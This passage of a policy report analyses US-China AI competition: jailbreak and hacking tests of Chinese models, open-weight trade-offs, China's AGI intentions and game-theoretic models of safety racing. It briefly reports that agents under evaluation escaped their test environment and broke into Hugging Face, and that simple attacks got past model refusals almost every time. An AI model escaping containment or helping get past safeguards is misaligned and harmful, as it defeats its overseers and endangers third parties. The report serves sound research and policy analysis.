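DeepSeek's later model, V4 Pro, was no better at resisting attacks. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI tested it with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. V4 Pro refused every request when asked directly, but attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. DeepSeek had evidently taught the model which requests to refuse, but had not made those refusals hold up under attack, even when the attack used a weakness that researchers already knew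 about from the previous model.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them even when testers used the most effective of 30 public attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were right.

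GLM-5.2 was much less cautious when requests did not state a harmful purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack, and it never refused. Such tasks are hard to police because security staff do the same work to test their own systems. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also failed to stop it from developing attacks or operating against a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, though the network was undefended.

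CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters running, while the downloaded Chinese models had only the refusals they learned in training. Part of the measured gap between the countries therefore reflects the difference between closed and open models. The Chinese models still give the public less protection, but a Chinese company with a closed model could quickly narrow this part of the gap by adding similar filters.

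In the second half of 2026, Chinese companies showed signs of taking hacking more seriously. According to NIST, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the company held back the weights for a time because of the cybersecurity risk. By the measures set out earlier, a delay for a stated safety reason is fairly strong evidence of safety effort. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department and that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for offensive hacking.

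### Concordia's view from Beijing

CAISI belongs to one side of the rivalry, so a Chinese monitor is a useful check. Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to run the same tests on American and Chinese models. The first report covered cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*).

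Concordia AI found that by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July, and reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Much of the rise probably reflects more capable models rather than less careful developers, but it does suggest that safeguards weren't keeping up.

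The split between misuse and loss of control fits the other evidence. A company loses customers and attracts lawsuits when its chatbot helps a criminal, so it has commercial reasons to improve refusals, but weaker reasons to work on dangers that may not appear until models are more capable. No company in the Index scored above a D+ for existential safety, and reviewers accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

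OpenAI's experience over the summer shows the risk of judging developers' safety by their documents. OpenAI had the top grade for risk assessment in the Index, but weeks later agents it was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Less capable models might not have been able to do this, so the absence of a similar Chinese incident is not good evidence that Chinese developers contain their models better.

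### Are open weights a danger or a safeguard?

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights and most leading American ones don't, which may be the largest practical difference between the two countries' approaches to safety. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the arguments for and against publishing weights.

After publishing the weights, a developer can no longer control how the model is used or fix its safeguards. Such a model can also be very cheap to use. At list prices, one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

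Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and no company can change the model or take it away. Researchers can examine its inner workings, which some of AISI's safety research requires. Low prices help defenders too.

Chinese companies and officials have other good reasons to favour open weights, though these don't make a model any safer. Scientific American reported that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* adds that open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may earn the country some goodwill.

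The loudest American critics of open models have a commercial interest in the matter, though that doesn't make their warnings wrong. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His colleague Dean Ball called a world dominated by open models "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, and free ones threaten that business. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* similarly argues that Anthropic's policy proposals would indirectly eliminate the company's main open competitors.

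The danger from open models depends largely on how close they are to the frontier, and that can change within months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested in August that the alarm might be greater than the threat, because Kimi K3 had done much worse than the best American models in the joint British and American hacking tests. That was reasonable at the time, but by December AISI had found Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly level with Claude Mythos 5, one of the two models that Washington restricted in June.

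Several proposals would make openness depend on the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing weights only when there is credible evidence that developers can reduce the risks. Just Security's article favours safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and notes that Anthropic has proposed the same. In China, according to Concordia AI, the legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe want a permanent centre to assess open models and sort them into three risk levels. They don't think open models urgently need regulating yet, but warn that a jump in capability could change that.

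The Chinese government has so far let its companies release open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. A Tech Policy Press article infers from this that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable. But in July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CNAS warns that without reliable tests for dangerous abilities, officials may misjudge which models to restrict, and a dangerous model released by mistake will spread around the world. By late October China had new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI didn't expect them to end open-weight releases.

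## Is China racing the United States towards the same goal?

The Chinese government clearly wants to lead the world in AI, but there is little sign that it is trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) before the United States does. Some of the people who run China's AI companies have aims much closer to Silicon Valley's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people expect to come before superintelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled humans.

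China's intentions matter because much American reasoning about AI depends on them. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. People who argue this way tend to treat three claims as one: that China wants to lead in AI, that it wants to build superintelligence first, and that it would speed up or slow down depending on what the United States does. But a country could want the world's most useful AI without wanting superintelligence, or could pursue superintelligence at the same pace whatever the United States did.

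### AI across the economy

In 2017 the State Council set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. China's main AI policy today is AI Plus, a programme for using AI in manufacturing, health care, education, scientific research and government services. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that AI Plus doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but only promises to "explore development paths" for it.

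Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology China's leaders care about most. But he thinks they see it as something that helps many industries, whereas Americans judge each new development by whether it means AGI is close.

Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He said Chinese companies were trying harder in several other contests: making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them, and building AI into cars, robots and other machines. He had made much the same case in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an American bet that having the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and a Chinese bet that wide use will matter more. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly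 describes a Chinese theory that models built for particular commercial needs will pay off sooner than frontier models.

It is much less clear whether China's bet is succeeding. CSIS compared three surveys of AI use, and their results differed. In 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations said they were using generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. A March 2025 survey found equal use in the two regions, and a November 2025 survey found that 26% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15% of working-age Chinese. China has a much clearer lead in factory robots, with more than five times as many in operation as the United States in 2024.

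Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 also supports the claim that China wants to lead in AI, but not the claim that it wants superintelligence first. It was his first keynote there, according to *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), so it is good evidence of how much AI now matters to him. In the speech, which Xinhua published as *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he placed AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which all changed whole economies and which no country kept to itself. He also called for open-source development and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). That was partly a complaint about American export controls, and a leader who was secretly racing might well say the same things in public.

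### What the money shows

Spending and investment figures make it hard to believe that China is matching the American effort to reach AGI. Alibaba's three-year AI budget is less than a tenth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Transformer adds that Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

But these budgets don't show that Chinese developers don't want superintelligence, because a company that wanted it badly but couldn't buy the chips would have a budget much like DeepSeek's. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that his company had stopped at its models' current size because it had run out of resources, not because he thought they were big enough. Chan also attributes the Chinese interest in efficiency partly to American chip controls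 and a shortage of capital.

How the state uses its resources is more informative. According to Transformer, a serious national attempt at AGI would need to pool the country's computing power, and the government has made no concerted move to do so. Chan reports that robots and other AI-driven machines are a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

The state is also spending heavily on chips. Chan compares the drive for a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get round American controls. This is China's closest equivalent to a crash programme. But a country also needs chips for phones, cars, weapons and ordinary AI services, so the programme would make sense even if China were not pursuing superintelligence.

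### What the founders want

The best evidence for a Chinese race to AGI is a leaked record of the investor meeting Liang held in May 2026. 李 and 温 obtained the record for the newspaper National Business Daily (*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026), and an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed it. DeepSeek had not officially confirmed it by October, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

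Liang said that DeepSeek worked only on the main path to AGI and that its products were by-products. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript, lists the steps he planned after today's agents: models that keep learning as they work, then models that can develop their own next version, and finally robots. He estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and had about a twentieth of the computing power.

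His stated ambition was to cut the gap to six months, or even three, which isn't quite the same as aiming to be first. He also said that his staff rarely worked overtime because research needs a relaxed atmosphere, which would be surprising if he saw himself as being in a race.

Other Chinese developers talk in similar terms. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, sees recursive self-improvement as a critical route to AGI but warns that it creates risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI (The Rundown AI, 2026, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*).

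Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. He thinks these companies see themselves as fast followers that can let American companies do the hard work on alignment and security and then use the results. If he is right, American cuts to safety research would also leave Chinese developers with less research to use.

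AGI may also mean different things in the two countries. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to develop through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden leap in software. She suspects that each side's vision reflects what it already has, which is factories in China and chips in the United States. That is plausible for many Chinese academics, but it doesn't fit Liang, whose plan puts self-improving software before robots. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though he admits this could change quickly.

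These companies are also becoming less separate from the state. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first round of outside funding in June, and 林 lists the national AI industry fund among the investors. Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan, so this is not a state takeover, but the government has now invested in a company whose founder says AGI is its only goal.

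Anthropic is the most worried about where this leads. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has called for tighter export controls and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. His warning is mainly about what would happen if China won, and it could be true even if Chinese leaders weren't trying to win. It is a reason to care about China's aims rather than evidence of what they are.

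### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The full headline of his article *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* adds that American companies are. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who quote his conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China doesn't yet appear to be running such a race.

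Transformer's article, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how the story of a race has benefited the people telling it. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

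Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of a race itself because AI competition has no finish line, unlike the space race, which ended on the Moon. They also argue that a lead does not last, because knowledge spreads to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. OpenAI's advance still helped competitors by showing them that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

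The lobbying record shows that American companies had a motive to exaggerate, but their claims may still be true. The Chinese government also helped start the story, since by Transformer's own account American fears of losing to China began with the State Council's 2017 plan. As Thompson observes, the case that Chinese companies aren't interested in AGI has also weakened since the Liang transcript.

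The critics make a stronger case that competition is fiercest among American companies. Arbel and Tokson note that the leading developers change places on performance rankings every month. Chinese models are about half a year behind, so an American company that delays a launch by six weeks is likely to lose ground to another American company first.

### A rival a few months behind

Yet a close rival can put pressure on the leader whatever the rival intends. Anthropic's customers can switch to a cheap DeepSeek model whether DeepSeek made it to win a race or to help factories. An American general worried about cyberattacks will also look at what Chinese models can do, regardless of whether the AI Plus plan mentions AGI.

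*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) explains why some people find even a competitor that is well behind alarming. According to what it calls the dominance doctrine, whoever achieves recursive self-improvement first, even by a few months, could gain a permanent lead and use it to neutralise every rival's defences. Anyone who believes this can't safely ignore a competitor six months behind, because that competitor might get there first if the leader paused.

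Sheehan partly agrees. He told Thompson that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each has reason to press on although both might be better off holding back. But he doubts that superintelligence would let one country dominate the other, and says that nuclear security specialists find the idea very hard to accept. Arbel and Tokson add that self-improving AI would still need chips, factories and electricity, so a rival could catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

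So China does add to the pressure on American companies. But if closeness creates pressure, much of it must come from other American companies, which are even closer.

What would relieve the pressure also depends on China's intentions, about which there is very little evidence. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that people who favour racing usually claim that China would race anyway. The record shows only that China speeds up in response to some American actions. It made chips a national priority after the export controls. In June 2026, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI as Anthropic described its own progress. Nobody knows whether China would slow down if the United States did, because the United States hasn't tried it. Beijing has rejected American calls to slow development,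 but it did so while American companies were still building as fast as they could.

### How a belief in a race can produce one

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could be dangerous, as well as the race itself. Arbel and Tokson describe how this could happen. One country invests more because it fears the other. The other sees the investment as a threat and responds, which seems to confirm the first country's fear. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and it can happen even if neither country wants a race.

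Chips are the clearest example so far. According to Transformer, the Biden administration restricted chip sales partly because officials feared that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate permanently. The controls spurred China's drive for self-sufficiency, and American officials can now point to that drive as evidence of a race. But China's ambition predates the controls. In 2014, its government already planned to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030.

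The belief can also weaken people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its plan for winning the race. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but the effect is plausible because American advocates of regulation have the same problem when someone mentions China.

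Rendall and colleagues fear that China may come to feel it has no choice but to race. They also point out that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race, because it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China.

### What would show that China had changed course?

The clearest sign that China was racing towards the same goal would be the government taking chips from many companies and giving them to one or two for very large training runs. This would be hard to hide completely, because other companies would notice the shortage. Other signs would be a shift of state money from robots and applications to frontier models, or an official plan that set a date for AGI instead of promising to explore it.

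Rendall and colleagues list secrecy and technology controls, which were typical of the nuclear arms race, as further signs of a race. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would publish even its strongest model, so withholding one would be a meaningful sign. China introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn of 2026. But a government might restrict a model because it is dangerous, or to retaliate against Washington, so a restriction is weak evidence of a race unless other signs appear with it.

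The Party's statements about superintelligence have changed recently. In November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs. Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, though the article didn't call for slowing down. The change could make Chinese policy more cautious or more competitive, because leaders who believe an intelligence explosion is possible have more reason both to fear one and to worry that the United States will get there first.

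## Why would a race lead competitors to take less care?

The usual explanation is that a company or country that moves faster keeps the benefit but shares the danger with everyone else, so it may take less care even though it could be among the first to suffer from a dangerous AI system it builds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who call this a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by not doing so. Researchers have modelled this mathematically, which helps show what has to be true for the explanation to work.

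### Two teams and a lead

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins the race, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's system succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

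Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses care s, the follower has two options:

- It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
- It can overtake by choosing care just below s − d, which is worth about s − d.

The follower gains by overtaking the leader if s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. So the leader can take care only up to d/e, or up to 1 if its lead is at least as large as the enmity, without giving the follower a reason to undercut it.

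Say the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose care of 0.8, the follower could win with care of just under 0.5. That would be worth about 0.5 to the follower, compared with 0.4 for letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.6, both options would be worth 0.3 and the follower would have no reason to overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a care level of only 0.3, and the risk is 70%. In both cases the leader takes less care because the follower might build, even though it never does.

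Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the e in this limit is the follower's, since the follower is deciding whether to overtake. If an American team leads, the limit depends on how much China would mind an American victory, or how much Americans think it would. A policy that widened the lead but frightened China could therefore reduce the care the leader can take. If the lead rose from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's maximum level of care would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

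The model also measures a lead relative to the capability a team would give up by taking every precaution, which it sets at one unit, so a lead of 0.3 is 30% of that amount. A six-month lead would be about 0.5 if full precautions added a year to development, but 0.1 if they added five years. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster would be 90%. Nobody knows which delay is closer to the truth, so the formula can't be used to estimate risk from an estimate of the American lead. It does explain why some people think a large lead would make AI safer.

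### Is it better to know how the rival is doing?

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. In their model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability decides most races, and a team gains little by taking less care.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the model gives no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows its rival is almost level takes hardly any care, because d/e is then close to zero. A team that knows nothing can't tell when its rival is that close. Sharing everything can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability if μ and enmity are both low, but complete ignorance is never riskier than either.

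That result would weaken the case for more openness between American and Chinese developers, but it comes from a model in which teams choose their level of care once and can't respond to each other. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and openness helps.

In that model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than AI could progress at full speed. There is no danger unless the best AI system exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, at which point a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Racing means developing AI at full speed, and pacing means developing it only as fast as safety knowledge improves.

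If the danger is low, both firms race, because the extra profit outweighs it. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing can both last. If the danger is high enough, permanent racing is not stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

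The limits of the middle range depend on three numbers. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β, and safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed. Racing adds 1 − g more progress than pacing does. If both firms race, each gains only (1 − g)(α − β) from that extra progress, because its rival's progress lowers its profits. This is the lower limit. The upper limit is (1 − g)α, the profit a firm gives up if it slows down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

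In this range both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In the same example, with a danger of 0.9, a leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of under 2% is enough to keep the race going. What each firm expects the other to do therefore decides the outcome, so talk of an unavoidable race could help cause one.

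In the main version of the model, pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. It waits for the follower to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. An American government that wanted to stay ahead of China would find that hard to accept. If safety research is too far behind when the race starts, the leader never waits.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so rivals see their progress only after a delay. During that delay, a firm that has promised to pace can race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival can't undo by racing later. If the danger is low, no amount of openness will produce pacing. If the danger is moderate and its maximum is low enough, pacing lasts only when the delay is short enough. If the danger is high enough, firms can pace despite long delays. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting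 an outside evaluator such as METR follow a company's internal progress, which would shorten the delay.

Faster detection isn't always better, though. In an earlier model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can stop for good but suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster, which is certain to come eventually. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. With intermediate trust, faster detection can make matters worse unless it is very fast, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

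Fudenberg and Koh think both models may also apply to the United States and China. If so, an American who is certain that China will never slow down is in the low-trust case, and better monitoring alone wouldn't change that person's mind about racing.

### Does it matter how many are racing?

In most of these models, extra competitors make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that when nobody knows anyone's capability, each team's level of care is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If μ and e are both 1, going from two teams to five cuts care from 0.5 to 0.2. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take less care, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

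*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies leads them to put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explained that they do so "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

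Tan (2025) applies much the same reasoning to the United States and China in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Investors facing great uncertainty normally wait, yet both governments are speeding up while acknowledging that AI could be catastrophic. If a country expects to suffer equally from a catastrophe whichever side causes it, the danger does not affect its decision about whether to go first.

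In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Polborn models players who compete by doing something unsafe that could destroy them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, which levels of danger can last depends only on the most reckless player, and additional players make everyone less reckless. The danger comes mainly from having at least two competitors. The United States already has several frontier developers, so on this view China would make the race more dangerous only if it were more reckless than any of them.

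More resources can also either raise or lower the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but if there are few enough companies, it also reduces the risk, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Limits on computing power, which people often propose as a safety measure, could therefore make a race between a few companies more dangerous.

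### How strong is the pressure?

Gan (November 2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the pressure to race. The model has three labs in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use to make models more capable. Faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at one lab ruins all three.

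Gan calculates how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. If one rule bound all the labs, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough. (The percentages refer to cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period.) A lab in a race would demand about 8.3%, made up of three parts:

- discounting (0.25%), because money is worth less the later it arrives
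- shared hazard (0.5%), because a lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates
- the contest (7.5%), because a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to become the market leader

The table gives Gan's results for several cases.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
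| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures are much less certain than they look. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 7.5% is therefore whatever the other two parts don't account for, and nobody has measured it.

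The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule also depends on the order of the calculation, because the contest and the shared hazard reinforce each other. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but if Gan removes the shared hazard first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%. Commercial rivalry is a large part of the problem in all these calculations, but whether it is the largest part depends on how dangerous AI is.

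Gan also calculated what happens if one lab alone slows to the common-rule speed. Its two rivals cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that one company can help by credibly committing to caution, since its competitors should then slow down too.

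More safety work doesn't remove the pressure to race. If every lab spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would raise their capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026 won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit the speed of development.

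Publishing every discovery immediately would remove the pressure, because no lab could then get ahead. But Gan models only American labs, and notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals. Leaving those rivals out of the model is a serious omission for any government worried about China.

### When competition rewards safety

None of these race models includes customers who will pay for a safer product. In most industries a careless company loses business, gets sued and pays more for insurance, so competition can make companies more careful.

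*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competition between businesses that build services on another company's AI model. In its example, travel agencies use chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Competing agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits.

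The frontier developer that supplies the model may spend too little on making it safer, because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Tsoy covers harms such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, which developers can reduce with more training data, and deliberately leaves out catastrophes.

Insurance and liability have similar limits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that harm a company's customers from accidents that harm other people. Markets handle the first kind, and small risks in general, fairly well because customers can leave, but they handle catastrophes that harm outsiders badly.

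One reason is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion risks causing $1 trillion of damage. Its owners can lose at most $100 billion, so they have no financial reason to prevent the other $900 billion of harm. The company may also expect a government bailout. Another reason to do too little safety research is that the company pays for it upfront, while competitors can often use the results.

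An insurer could correct some of this by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more. But insurance also weakens developers' reason to be careful, since somebody else pays for the accident, and insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers. Trout would like one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the companies it covers, to insure the major AI developers against catastrophes. He thinks this is unlikely unless a law requires it. Trout has an interest in the matter because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company didn't fund the research.

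The market rewards safety when the customer can notice the harm, the victim can trace it to a company and the company can afford to pay for it. These conditions hold for wrong answers, leaked data and many hijacked agents. They mostly don't hold for a pandemic that somebody started with a model's help, or for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. The market also does little about misuse of an open-weight model, since the developer may never learn who used it. Governments competing over military AI don't face this market pressure, because they have no customers or insurers.

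### Which assumptions matter for the United States and China?

How much care competitors take depends heavily on how much arriving first matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest c − s is certain to win, but in Gan's, a one-year head start only multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If arriving early mattered half as much in Gan's model, racing labs would spend 8% of their compute on capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, those figures would be 95% and 81%. People who expect the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance should therefore expect much more corner-cutting than people who think the AI race has no end point.

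Most of the models also treat the competitors as equals. Tan's has two identical players, though he acknowledges that the real race may involve private companies and smaller countries. An American developer has rivals at home and in China, and each limits the developer's care to its own value of d/e. Suppose the developer is ahead of two rivals: an American one that is 0.1 behind and has an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese one that is 0.4 behind and has an enmity of 1. The American rival would limit the developer's care to 0.5, but the Chinese rival would limit it to 0.4, despite being much further behind. If the Chinese rival's enmity were only 0.5, its limit would be 0.8, and removing China from the race would not change the developer's care. These invented numbers show that China's effect depends on its enmity as well as how close it is.

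For a race to make competitors less careful, the follower must also be able to catch up by cutting corners on safety. If Chinese companies are behind because they are short of chips, skipping a few weeks of safety tests won't put them in front, and an American leader could take more care than the simple formula suggests.

Care doesn't necessarily slow a developer down, either. Holding back a finished model for another month of tests clearly does. But protecting an AI agent against hijacking makes it easier to sell, and a developer that understands its models better may also improve them faster. It is wrong to treat these last two kinds of safety work as a subtraction from capability.

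The argument also assumes that a disaster would hurt both countries. That is plausible for loss of control over a very powerful system, and for a pandemic. A cyberattack on American hospitals might not harm China. If a disaster would hurt only the country that caused it, the follower would have less reason to overtake and more reason to let the leader take the risk.

The models can't be used to estimate how much competition with China has reduced care so far. Nobody has measured either country's enmity, and the models treat a company or a country as a single decision-maker, leaving out courts, elections and safety staff who object. They also predict much the same behaviour whether the rival is in Beijing or San Francisco, so if an American company shortens its safety tests, they don't identify which competitor it was worried about.

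## Has competition from China reduced safety work at US companies?

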